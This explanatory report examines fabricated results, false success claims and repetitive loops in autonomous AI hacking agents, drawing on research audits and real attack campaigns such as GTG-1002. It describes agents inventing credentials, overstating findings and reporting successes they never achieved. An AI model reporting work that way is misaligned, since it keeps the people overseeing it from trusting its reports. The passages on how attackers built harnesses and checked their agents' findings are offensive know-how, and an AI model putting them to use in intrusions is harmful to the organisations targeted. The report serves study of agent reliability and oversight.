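# Fabricated results and repetitive loops in long AI hacking runs, and the human checkpoints meant to catch them

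## What is an autonomous hacking agent, and what counts as an error in its work?

An autonomous hacking agent is a computer program that looks for weaknesses in computer systems and tries to exploit them, using a language model to choose each step. Companies and researchers use such agents to test defences, and criminals and state services use them to break in. A person usually names the target and the goal, then leaves the agent to work for minutes or hours. In most of the operations that Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an authorised test in which ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers designed, worked for 16 hours on a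 live university network of about 8,000 machines.

Over that many hours, an agent makes mistakes and presents some of them as facts in its final report. How this happens depends on how the agent works.

### The agent loop

An agent has two parts, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define it: a model and a harness. The harness is the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools, keeps its records and decides when it stops. The model only turns text into more text and cannot scan a network or open a web page by itself. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Lin and colleagues also ran as a hacking agent:

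1. The harness assembles a prompt containing the task, the rules and a list of available tools.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses again.
5. The loop ends when the model writes a message that requests no tool.

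A run is one attempt at one task, from instruction to stop, and its trajectory is the full record of actions, results and stated reasoning. Unless the harness applies its own limit or test, the run ends when the model writes that the work is finished, which leaves room for error.

The prompt grows with every pass, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models with windows of 400,000 and one million tokens, on tasks where a single run could produce several hundred thousand tokens. Trouble can start before the window is full, because of what *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes as "context rot", in which the model recalls details less accurately as the window holds more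 text.

Most harnesses deal with the context window's limit by compaction. When the text fills most of the window, typically 90 to 95 per cent, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, removes the old text and lets the agent continue from the summary. Some harnesses also blank out old tool outputs, or give the agent a file for notes. Compaction has been described as "lossy by design". *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) states that discarded information is unavailable to the model in later steps, so the agent has to fetch it again or do without.

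A summary can also introduce errors. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summarising prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 of them call for decisions or next steps. The resulting summary mixes what the tools returned with what the summarising model concluded, and the agent cannot tell the two apart afterwards. Min and Chen also traced 35 failed runs on simulated everyday computer tasks. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure followed a specific line in a summary, and no tool output supported 22 of those lines.

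In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that an agent tends to repeat finished work when a summary omits it, and can stop too soon when a summary presents a tentative finding as settled. Their test was severe, since it cut the history to about a tenth of its length and allowed no extra steps. Salle and colleagues saw much less harm to task scores. For two models with million-token windows, compacting early rather than late made no measurable difference. They attribute this to progress that stays on disk, where the agent can reread it, but a hacking agent has that protection only for what it saves to a file.

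### Tests, exercises and the phases of an attack

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A capture-the-flag exercise is a practice attack in which success means retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. The two require many of the same skills, but retrieving the flag proves that the exercise succeeded, whereas in a penetration test somebody has to decide what would count as proof.

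*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into five phases, which let an auditor locate where a run went wrong.

| Phase | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Finding the target | Identify a machine it can reach and the service running there |
| Confirming the weak point | Establish that the vulnerable page or interface exists on this machine |
| Meeting preconditions | Obtain whatever the attack needs first, such as a login |
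| Triggering the flaw | Make the vulnerable software misbehave in the intended way |
| Verifying the result | Extract evidence that the attack worked |

For the last phase, Yu and colleagues accept only evidence that the task specifies in advance, such as the contents of a named file or the output of a named command. The agent must also have obtained it through the weakness under test, so a correct guess does not count.

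### Five errors and what they resemble

Researchers often call all these mistakes hallucinations. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) applies the word to any action unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or what it currently observes. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) extends it to fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of an agent's work. Under definitions this broad, an invented password and a misread error page are both hallucinations, although a reviewer would look for them in different ways.

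A **fabricated result** is a fact, output or credential that the agent reports but never observed. The most similar error is a misread output, where the agent received something and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Wang and colleagues found in a pilot that annotators disagreed about such cases, so they wrote a rule. If the agent asserted something it had not observed, the error is a fabrication. If the observation was in the agent's input and the agent misread or dropped it, the error is one of interpretation. If the agent had adequate information and still chose badly, the error is a wrong decision. Under this rule, a reviewer can settle most cases from the trajectory, for example by searching the tool outputs for a password the agent reported.

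Forgetting something real is a different error from inventing something false, and *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, separates the two. Two researchers categorized 200 failed runs for *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), which describes hacking agents that found valid credentials early but no longer had them when they needed them. *MazeRunner* (2026) also lists forgotten clues separately from attacks on hallucinated targets.

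An **overstated finding** is a real observation that the agent reports as more important or better proved than it is. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) mentions both this error and fabrication. The agent reported "critical discoveries" that turned out to be public information, and it supplied credentials that did not work. A credential that fails is only a hint of fabrication, because the agent may have copied a real password that had expired.

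A **false success** is a run that the agent reports as complete although the task's evidence is missing or invalid. In one run that Yu and colleagues audited, the target returned a fault page with status code 500, the general code for an internal server error. The agent treated the step as done and carried on as if it could already run commands on the machine. Partial success can look similar. Another agent in the study ran a command on the target that wrote the required number to a file, but the agent could not then read the number back. If it had reported exactly that, the run would have been a failure but not a false success.

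A **repeated-action loop** is a stretch of a run in which the agent retries an action or idea that has already failed, without new evidence. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that kept submitting the same edit to a script after an explicit warning not to re-run it. Retrying is often sensible when a connection times out or a service is still starting up, because conditions may have changed by the second attempt. A retry is part of a loop when nothing has changed since the last failure, either in the target or in what the agent has learned. An agent can also loop by waiting. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that sent a question to the wrong colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for the reply.

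A **runaway loop** is repetition that continues because of a defect in the harness, which has no effective limit to end it. The concept comes from *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calls it an infinite agentic loop and distinguishes it from legitimate iteration. An agent that retries an invalid password 50 times and then hits a turn limit has been in a repeated-action loop, but not a runaway loop, because the limit worked. A runaway loop need not contain a failed action. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports agents that responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* adds that a limit can be useless if a developer sets it badly or attaches it to a part of the program that the loop never passes through.

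None of these definitions includes intent. A false statement is deception only if the agent had the information to recognise it as false and made it in order to mislead, which the final report cannot establish. The trajectory provides some evidence. If the agent noted in its reasoning that a login failed and then reported that it worked, deception is a possible explanation. But if a summary had already listed the login as working, the agent may have just repeated the summary.

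### One run, error by error

Suppose an instructor sets up a small web server as a practice target and hides a flag in a file on it. The instructor tells the agent to log in to the administration page and retrieve the flag. The harness allows 60 tool calls.

The agent finds the server and the login page. The server displays an old version number, and the agent writes in its notes that it has confirmed a critical flaw. It has seen only the version number, so this is an overstated finding. At call 14, it requests a page behind the login, receives an error page with the heading "Administration", and records that it has access. This is a misread output, because the agent drew the wrong conclusion from a real page.

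At call 20 the agent notes that the administrator's password is "maple-42". No tool output contains that string, so the password is a fabricated result. A few calls later the context window fills up, and the harness replaces the history with a summary. The summary lists the password next to the server's address in the same form, and it omits the outputs that would have shown that only the address came from a tool.

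The agent first tries to log in at call 26, and the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable. The agent reasonably tries again at call 27, but this time the server rejects the password. The agent then submits the same password in calls 28 to 60 and is rejected all 33 times, which is a repeated-action loop. The call limit then ends the loop. If the harness had counted only calls to new pages toward that limit, the attempts could have gone on indefinitely, and the run would also have contained a runaway loop.

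When prompted by the harness for a closing report, the agent writes that it has obtained administrator access and completed the task. This is a false success, since the report contains no flag. Yu and colleagues classify a failed run by the phase in which its main obstacle occurred. Here that is the third phase, because the agent never had a working login.

### Why security work exposes these errors

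Many claims in security work can be tested against the target, such as whether a password opens an account or whether a file has the contents the agent reported. An evidence check, meaning a test separate from the agent's own judgement, can therefore settle these claims in a way it could not settle a market forecast. The agent's written report alone is not enough, because "Logged in as administrator with maple-42" reads the same whether or not anybody logged in. Yu and colleagues checked 360 runs by hand and found 69 valid successes where the agents had reported 132.

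Lin and colleagues compared ten security professionals with several agents on the same university network. Eight of the professionals submitted only valid findings. For the other two, 83 and 75 per cent of findings were valid. The figures for the two versions of ARTEMIS were 82 and 55 per cent, and the three other agents that submitted findings ranged from 57 to 80 per cent. The samples are small, with no more than 13 findings from any participant, and the models date from 2025.

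### Catch rate and false alarm rate

A valid share describes what an agent hands in. Judging a checkpoint, any point at which a person can inspect, approve, correct or stop the work, takes two other figures. Suppose a reviewer goes through 100 claims from an agent, of which 20 are false:

| | Reviewer flags the claim | Reviewer accepts the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 14 | 6 | 20 |
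| True claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of errors the checkpoint detects, here 14 of 20, or 70 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of sound claims it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who rejects every claim has a perfect catch rate but also a false alarm rate of 100 per cent.

The value of a warning also depends on how common errors are. In the table, 14 of the 22 flagged claims are false. If only 2 claims in 100 were false and the reviewer worked as well as before, about seven in eight warnings would be mistaken.

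A catch rate is harder to measure than a valid share because it requires counting the errors the reviewer missed as well as those the reviewer caught. ARTEMIS has a module that checks findings before submission, but the module's catch rate can't be calculated from ARTEMIS's 82 per cent valid share, which excludes any false claims the module stopped. To measure a catch rate, an experimenter has to plant known errors or test every claim against the target, including those the reviewer accepted.

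## What have real attacks revealed about fabricated results and human approval?

The most fully described attack of this kind is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, describes the link more cautiously as "likely China nexus". A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the attribution "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

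### What the agents did and what they got wrong

The attackers built a harness that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. The harness also tracked the attack's state, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions. The agents recorded the services, credentials and data they found in text files, so an operator could resume an attack days later or hand it to a colleague. A false entry in those files could also have passed to the next session.

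Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic wrote that the agents "frequently" overstated findings and "occasionally" fabricated data. The failed credentials and the public "discoveries" described earlier came from this campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December 2025 that agents had also reported success when they had failed. His written testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In it, he also wrote that the models "frequently hallucinated", a phrase that covers both the false credentials and the false successes. Anthropic's public statements therefore leave it unclear whether fabrication was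 common or rare.

These errors would have hurt the attackers in different ways. A false credential fails at the first login, which wastes a little time and may trigger an alert on the victim's side. Public information labelled as secret wastes the time of whoever reads it, and no login attempt will expose the mistake. A false report of success could do more damage, because the operator may approve the next phase believing that the agent has access it does not have.

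### The operators' decisions and the minutes they took

People made four kinds of decision in the campaign. They started each attack by entering a target, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and chose what data to take and keep. In its public summary, Anthropic estimates that there were "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

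Anthropic's full report gives the agents' and operators' times for two examples. The last column shows the operator's time as a share of the two combined.

| Example | Agent | Operator | Operator's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it to get in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 4% at the midpoints, 1 to 14% at the extremes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 5% at the midpoints, 1 to 14% at the extremes |

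In the first row, the midpoints are 150 minutes of agent work and 6 minutes of human work, so the human share is about 4 per cent (6 of 156 minutes). The 14 per cent figure pairs the longest review with the shortest agent run, a combination that was probably rare. If an operator made four to six decisions per campaign and each took 2 to 20 minutes, the total was between 8 minutes and 2 hours. Anthropic presents the two cases as examples and does not call them averages.

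The operators could not have read the trajectory in a few minutes. An agent that acts once every ten seconds, far below the peak rate in this campaign, takes 360 actions in an hour. An operator who reviewed that hour in ten minutes would have less than two seconds per action. The operators must have relied mostly on what the agent wrote for them, and in both examples the agent produced a report before the operator made a decision.

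Anthropic adds that the errors required "careful validation of all claimed results", which is hard to reconcile with reviews this short. It does not describe how the operators validated results. They may have checked only the claims that mattered for the next step, or done the checking outside the minutes Anthropic counted. They may also have left much of it to the next phase of the attack, where a bad password would fail.

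The harness included one check that used evidence from outside the model. When an agent tested a weakness, a successful attempt could make the target's server contact a machine that the attackers controlled. The agent still had to interpret that connection. No similar check could show that a stolen document was secret or valuable.

The operator's decisions also covered only part of each attack. In the first example, the agent had already tested its attack against the target before the operator approved exploitation. In the second, it had logged in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before the operator reviewed anything. The operator could still decide which data to keep, but the earlier actions might already have set off an alarm.

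### The missing error counts

Anthropic has not published how many results the agents reported, how many were false, or how many of the false ones an operator caught, so outsiders cannot calculate the fabrication rate or the share of fabrications that human review caught. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made much the same complaint in comments quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Easterly wrote that outsiders did not know where the model hallucinated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the outputs were.

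The known failures do not show what share of false results human operators catch before approving them. Suppose an agent reports 50 credentials, 10 of them false. An operator who tests all 50 before approving their use catches all 10. If another operator approves all 50, none are caught and the 10 fail at login. In both cases the attackers learn that the credentials are bad, and an investigator could truthfully write that the agent claimed credentials that did not work.

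Fabricated results are even harder to count because Anthropic mainly sees how customers use Claude. If an operator tested a password in another program, Claude's records wouldn't show the test. If an agent invented something and nobody acted on it, both the attackers and Anthropic could miss the error.

### The dispute over autonomy

Several outside experts doubted that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time while everyone else got flattery, refusals and nonsense. But Anthropic's figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how well it did it, so an agent can carry out nine tenths of an operation and still return many false findings.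 Graham told Congress that most of the campaign's intrusion attempts failed.

In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, argued that it is difficult to chain the phases of an attack together without human validation. Mitrokotsa took the false credentials as a sign that people had to correct the agent, and saw the campaign as "a hybrid model" under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also thought the autonomy was probably overstated, but found the account of hallucinated findings and few successes believable. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial and thought the news was that AI had largely coordinated them.

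Anthropic conceded part of this. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the harness, which people had done. Klein said the agent began penetration testing only after a person had reviewed its list of the target's systems, and called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

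Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Anthropic's report refers to tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the attacks. Graham's written testimony refers to campaign tasks, and his spoken testimony to work that previously required people. Including the work of building the harness, which is not a step in any one attack, would probably lower the AI's share. The operators' share of the time, around 4 or 5 per cent in the two examples, is a separate measure, since a short decision can determine what an agent does for hours.

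The attackers' working hours, as Klein describes them, suggest that the agents were not highly independent. Judging by the usage logs, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and was apparently inactive on a Chinese holiday. Agents that needed no human input could have continued overnight. Most likely, they stopped when they needed a human decision and waited for someone to return to work, although the attackers may also have chosen those hours for other reasons.

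Other critics objected that outsiders could not check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that help defenders recognise an attack. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology companies and research labs. Anthropic also corrected the request rate in its public summary a day later, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still far faster than a person could type commands, but ordinary scanning software reaches it easily, so speed alone is weak evidence that a model was making the decisions.

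The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "partially autonomous", the description that best fits the evidence. Agents worked alone for hours at a time, but people built the system, picked the targets and decided whether each attack went ahead.

### Invented account numbers in an AWS intrusion

Anthropic could read what its model wrote, but investigators usually have only the traces an attacker leaves on the victim's systems. Some investigators treat apparent fabrications in those traces as a sign that AI was involved.

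In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) analyse one such case for the security company Sysdig. On 28 November 2025, an attacker entered an organisation's account on the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS), using credentials that the organisation had left in public storage. The attacker gained administrator rights within eight minutes and eventually used 19 identities.

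Brucato and Clark saw two signs of hallucination. The attacker tried to enter the victim's other AWS accounts, but the list of account numbers included 123456789012 and 210987654321, which were not the victim's. The attacker also uploaded a script that tried to download training code from a repository under Anthropic's name, but Brucato and Clark found that no such repository existed.

The account numbers are weak evidence of AI use. AWS uses 123456789012 as a sample account number in its documentation, and the other number is the same digits in reverse. A language model, which has learned from that documentation, would leave the same trace as a person who copied an example and forgot to replace the number. A clue supports AI use only to the extent that it is more common in AI-assisted attacks than in others. Nobody has published how often such placeholders appear in either group, but suppose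 they appear in 30 per cent of AI-assisted attacks and 10 per cent of the rest. For an investigator who starts with even odds, finding one raises the probability of AI use to 75 per cent. If they appear in 25 per cent of the rest, the probability rises only to about 55 per cent.

The repository is somewhat better evidence, because no manual would give the address of something that does not exist. But a comment in the script reads "if exists", and the script continues if the download fails, so whoever or whatever wrote that line did not treat the repository as certain. The name may also have come from the victim, since another part of the attacker's code saved data to one of the victim's storage areas, called "anthropic-staging". GitHub, the site in the address, also shows outsiders the same "not found" page for a private repository as for a missing one.

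The case for AI use is stronger when the clues are combined. The attacker named one session "claude-session", and the code had extensive comments and error handling even though it appeared quickly. Volexity, another security company, also combined clues when it attributed a different campaign to users of language models. It cited the campaign's pace, its variety and some nonsensical decisions, while warning that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence", as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

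Even if a model did write the code, that does not prove it fabricated a result. Brucato and Clark had the victim's logs and the attacker's scripts, but no record of what a model told its operator. A model might have offered 123456789012 as a placeholder, and the operator might have mistakenly run the script without replacing it. Either way, the requests to the wrong accounts failed, and the intrusion succeeded without them.

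### Whether fabrication still hinders attackers

Fabrication continued to turn up in 2026, including in attack code that worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group's script for getting past the second login step of a widely used administration tool by exploiting a weakness that the tool's makers did not yet know about. The script's explanatory text included a severity score that Google's analysts judged to be hallucinated, one of several reasons for their high confidence that AI had helped to write the script. Publicly known weaknesses often receive an official score, but this one was still secret, so the score must have come from the script's author. The false score did not affect what the code did. Google alerted the tool's maker, possibly before anyone had used the script in an attack.

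Some attackers expect models to hallucinate. Google also examined PROMPTSPY, malicious Android software that sends a description of the screen to a language model, which replies with taps and swipes to perform. PROMPTSPY's developers included rules against hallucination in the model's instructions. It is unknown whether the rules worked.

Other attackers test what their agents report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes several methods:

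- A Russian-speaking criminal's agents re-tested each finding for working access, and only findings that passed went into the report.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, tested stolen keys and logins before using or selling them.
- A Chinese-speaking group instructed its agents to require evidence, and ran their attack code against copies of the target product in a laboratory.
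- A French-speaking hacktivist assigned some agents to vet findings from different AI models.

Some of these methods are more reliable than others. A login attempt or a laboratory test checks a finding against evidence. Telling the model to require evidence leaves it to judge what counts as evidence, and a second model that only reads the first one's findings may repeat its mistake. Still, the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked, a higher proportion than GTG-1002 achieved. The targets differed, so this isn't evidence that the hacktivist's checking was better.

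It is harder to establish whether fabrication is still a serious obstacle. In November 2025, Anthropic called it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Its September 2026 report describes agents that broke into organisations and stole data for hours or days with minimal supervision, and it does not mention fabrication as a difficulty in any of the cyber operations. This omission is only weak evidence of improvement, because Anthropic selected the most notable cases, and an operation ruined by false findings would be less likely to qualify. None of the reports gives error rates that would show whether newer models fabricate less. The attackers' methods suggest another explanation, that fabrication became easier to tolerate because software can test thousands of stolen keys automatically and lose almost no time on a false one.

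Automatic tests of this kind do not show what stolen information means or what it is worth. That may be one reason people still reviewed the results themselves, but it is uncertain how well they could do so. Anthropic found that operators in the ShinyHunters cases often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI. Such operators would have trouble noticing that an agent had misdescribed a database, though they could still tell when a password failed.

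An operation can also produce more material than a reviewer can check. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) gives the security company Gambit Security's account of attacks on Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* cites later figures from Gambit, including 1,088 recovered prompts and 5,317 commands that AI executed. That is about one prompt for every five commands, so a person seems to have intervened far more often than in the GTG-1002 campaign. But the operation also generated 2,597 intelligence reports on the contents of 305 servers, and Gambit's figures don't show how many were accurate or how many anyone read. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have both dismissed the claim of a breach.

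In a later case, attackers removed people from even more of the work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group of agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, with no operator troubleshooting. The agents resolved errors as they arose, according to CyberInsider. This works for errors that produce a message, such as a scan that crashes, but an invented finding produces no message and looks like a success, so an agent will not start troubleshooting it.

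## How often do agents report a success they did not achieve?

Researchers who build the target know in advance what proof of success looks like and can keep every trajectory, so they can count false reports in a way that outsiders to a real attack cannot. In the most detailed count for hacking agents, a 360-run audit by Yu and colleagues, about 48 per cent of the claimed successes were false.

### How the audit worked

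Yu and colleagues built 20 tasks around publicly known flaws, most of them in web software, with catalogue numbers from 2014 to 2023. For each task, they set up a vulnerable machine in an isolated network. They gave the agent the machine's address, the flaw's catalogue number and an objective, such as returning the contents of a particular file. The agent did not see the software's source code or the criteria for success.

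The researchers tested three systems. PentestGPT is an assistant that plans the test and proposes commands, which a human operator runs. PentestAgent runs its own commands in a simple loop. EnIGMA also works alone, but its developers designed it for capture-the-flag exercises and gave it interactive terminal tools. Each system attempted each of the 20 tasks three times with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the more capable GPT-5.1, for a total of 360 runs.

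Agents could choose their own tools and commands, as long as they obtained the required evidence through the flaw under test. One task concerned Heartbleed, a flaw that leaks fragments of a server's memory. The agent had to recover a requested value from the leaked memory, and it received no credit for just describing the flaw accurately.

Explaining why a run failed takes more judgement than checking for a named output. Two of the researchers independently labelled 60 failed runs with nine possible causes, and a third expert helped to settle their disagreements. One label, which this section calls a verification error, covers agents that applied a wrong test of success or took weak evidence as proof. The two researchers agreed about this label in 82 per cent of the runs. Since two people will agree on some runs by chance, Yu and colleagues also give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

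κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two readers agreed on verification errors in 82 per cent of runs, which is reasonable for a label of this kind. Kappa was 0.64, which implies chance agreement of about 50 per cent, because (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. Yu and colleagues publish no agreement figure for whether a run succeeded or failed. That verdict is probably more reliable, since the reader looks for a specified output, although deciding whether the agent reached it by the right route can still take interpretation.

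### What the 48 per cent measures

The agents claimed 132 successes, of which 69 were valid and 63 (47.7 per cent) were false. Sampling error alone would put the true share of false claims between about 39 and 56 per cent. The real uncertainty is wider, because the 360 runs consisted of 18 runs on each of 20 tasks, and runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Other percentages from the same audit are easy to confuse with this one:

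| Measure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed successes that were false | 63 of 132 | 48% |
| Failed runs that ended in a false claim of success | 63 of 291 | 22% |
| All runs that ended in a false claim of success | 63 of 360 | 18% |
| Failed runs with a verification error at any point | 145 of 291 | 49.8% |

A verification error in the middle of a run does not always lead to a false final claim. Only 63 runs ended in a false claim, so at least 82 of the 145 runs with a verification error did not. In those runs, the agent may have wrongly concluded that a step had worked, carried on, and later stopped for another reason, such as reaching a turn limit.

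Few of these agents had carried out a sound attack and failed only at the last step. Verifying the result was the main obstacle in only 11 of the 291 failed runs. In about three quarters of the failed runs, the agent got stuck confirming the vulnerability or trying to trigger it. An agent that mistakes weak evidence for proof is therefore usually far from success, so a reviewer who assumes that only the final detail needs checking will often be wrong.

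### The forms that false success takes

Some agents mistake an error response for the output of a command. In the case of the server fault page described earlier, the agent had tried to make the server run a command that returns an account name, but it never received a name. A fault page can look like progress because it shows that the server reacted to the request, but a server may return the same page for a malformed request.

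Other agents guessed the answer or relied on an assumed value. Such a guess can be correct, because standard installations of the same software contain many identical files and a model may know what a file usually contains without having read it on the target machine. The final report would then give the right value, and a reader could tell only from the trajectory that it had not come from that machine.

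Agents also obtained output by a route unrelated to the flaw under test. For example, an agent asked to read a file through a flaw in an upload page might instead log in with a default password and open the file. The contents are real, and the weak password would be worth reporting in a commercial penetration test. But if the agent reports that the upload flaw works, the client may repair the upload page and leave the password unchanged. Yu and colleagues do not say how many of the 63 false claims took each form, so it is unclear how far the 48 per cent would fall if any genuine output counted as a success.

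An agent's report of success can also be false when the agent really carried out every step. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Overstated success accounts for 235 (69.3 per cent) of the false claims in that study. The percentage is a share of false claims, so it does not show how often coding agents' reports are false.

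### Why the three systems differed

Verification error rates varied far more between systems than between the two models. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Yu and colleagues published.

| System | Model | Valid successes in 60 runs | Failed runs | Failed runs with a verification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | GPT-4.1 | 4 | 56 | 18 (32.1%) |
| PentestGPT | GPT-5.1 | 15 | 45 | 3 (6.7%) |
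| PentestAgent | GPT-4.1 | 6 | 54 | 26 (48.1%) |
| PentestAgent | GPT-5.1 | 19 | 41 | 17 (41.5%) |
| EnIGMA | GPT-4.1 | 13 | 47 | 38 (80.9%) |
| EnIGMA | GPT-5.1 | 12 | 48 | 43 (89.6%) |

With GPT-5.1 in all three systems, the rate ranged from 6.7 to 89.6 per cent, so the model alone cannot explain the differences. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 lowered the rate by about 25 percentage points in PentestGPT and 7 in PentestAgent. The rate rose by about 9 points in EnIGMA, but that was only five more runs.

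PentestGPT's human operator may not be the explanation, because the operator was not there to catch errors. Under the audit's rules, the operator only ran the proposed commands and returned their output. Two other features may have helped. PentestGPT has a separate module for interpreting output, and a run could end without success when the system indicated that it had no further step to offer. Yu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

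EnIGMA found that the agent often took weak signals for proof and could keep refining an attack on the wrong part of the target. The form of the evidence may also matter. In many capture-the-flag exercises the flag has a distinctive format, whereas the evidence in this audit could be an account name or a number, which is easier to mistake for something else.

The three systems also differ in how they plan, which tools they use and what they remember, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. A cleaner experiment would run one system twice and change only the part that judges the results. Yu and colleagues also do not break down the 132 claims by system, so readers cannot calculate what share of each system's success claims were false. A low rate of verification errors does not indicate skill either, since PentestGPT with GPT-4.1 made far fewer of them than EnIGMA but completed only four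 runs.

### Successes that agents missed or doubted

Agents also make the opposite error of reaching the goal without recognising it. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring problems in the failure logs of VulnBot, a system of several cooperating agents. VulnBot had solved 44 per cent of a set of web-based capture-the-flag challenges using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

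Sometimes the flag appeared in the middle of a long output, for example among many configuration values, and the model left it out of its summary, noting only that it had collected the values. In longer runs, agents doubted and rechecked flags they already held and raised false alarms about them. In other cases, an agent could already run commands on the target but judged the attack a failure and took a detour that roughly doubled the length of the run.

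VulnBot also sometimes declared a stage complete when it had only worked out how an attack might proceed. Making such an agent more cautious overall might reduce its false claims but lead it to doubt more of its real results. Searching the raw output for the flag's known format would address both problems in a capture-the-flag exercise, but rarely in a penetration test.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues give no counts for these errors, and they were comparing VulnBot with their own system. They also infer that most of VulnBot's failed runs ended on the agent's own judgement, because those runs lasted an average of 32.8 of the 40 permitted rounds. That average shows only that some did, since it would be almost the same if a quarter of the runs had stopped after 11 rounds and the rest had used all 40.

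*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) measured how often agents fail to report a success in tasks that involve navigating and handling objects. The test environment recorded whether they had reached the goal. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached it in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this error in only four episodes. The gap suggests that recognising a finished task is a separate ability from finishing it, though neither figure can be applied to hacking.

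### Why an agent's own verdict is weak evidence

When a model judges whether its action worked, its input contains its plan and earlier conclusions as well as the tool's output. Yu and colleagues argue that judging success should not depend only on the loop that produced the actions. They cite earlier research in which language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

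A claim of completion may also be little more than the agent's way of ending a run. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on tasks that the researchers had made harder. Four of the six text-based agents ended 99 to 100 per cent of those runs with the action that signals completion, and 54 to 85 per cent of the runs that ended this way had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 signalled completion in only about 65 per cent of runs, but 55 and 58 per cent of those had failed, so their signal was no more reliable than that of the best of the other four.

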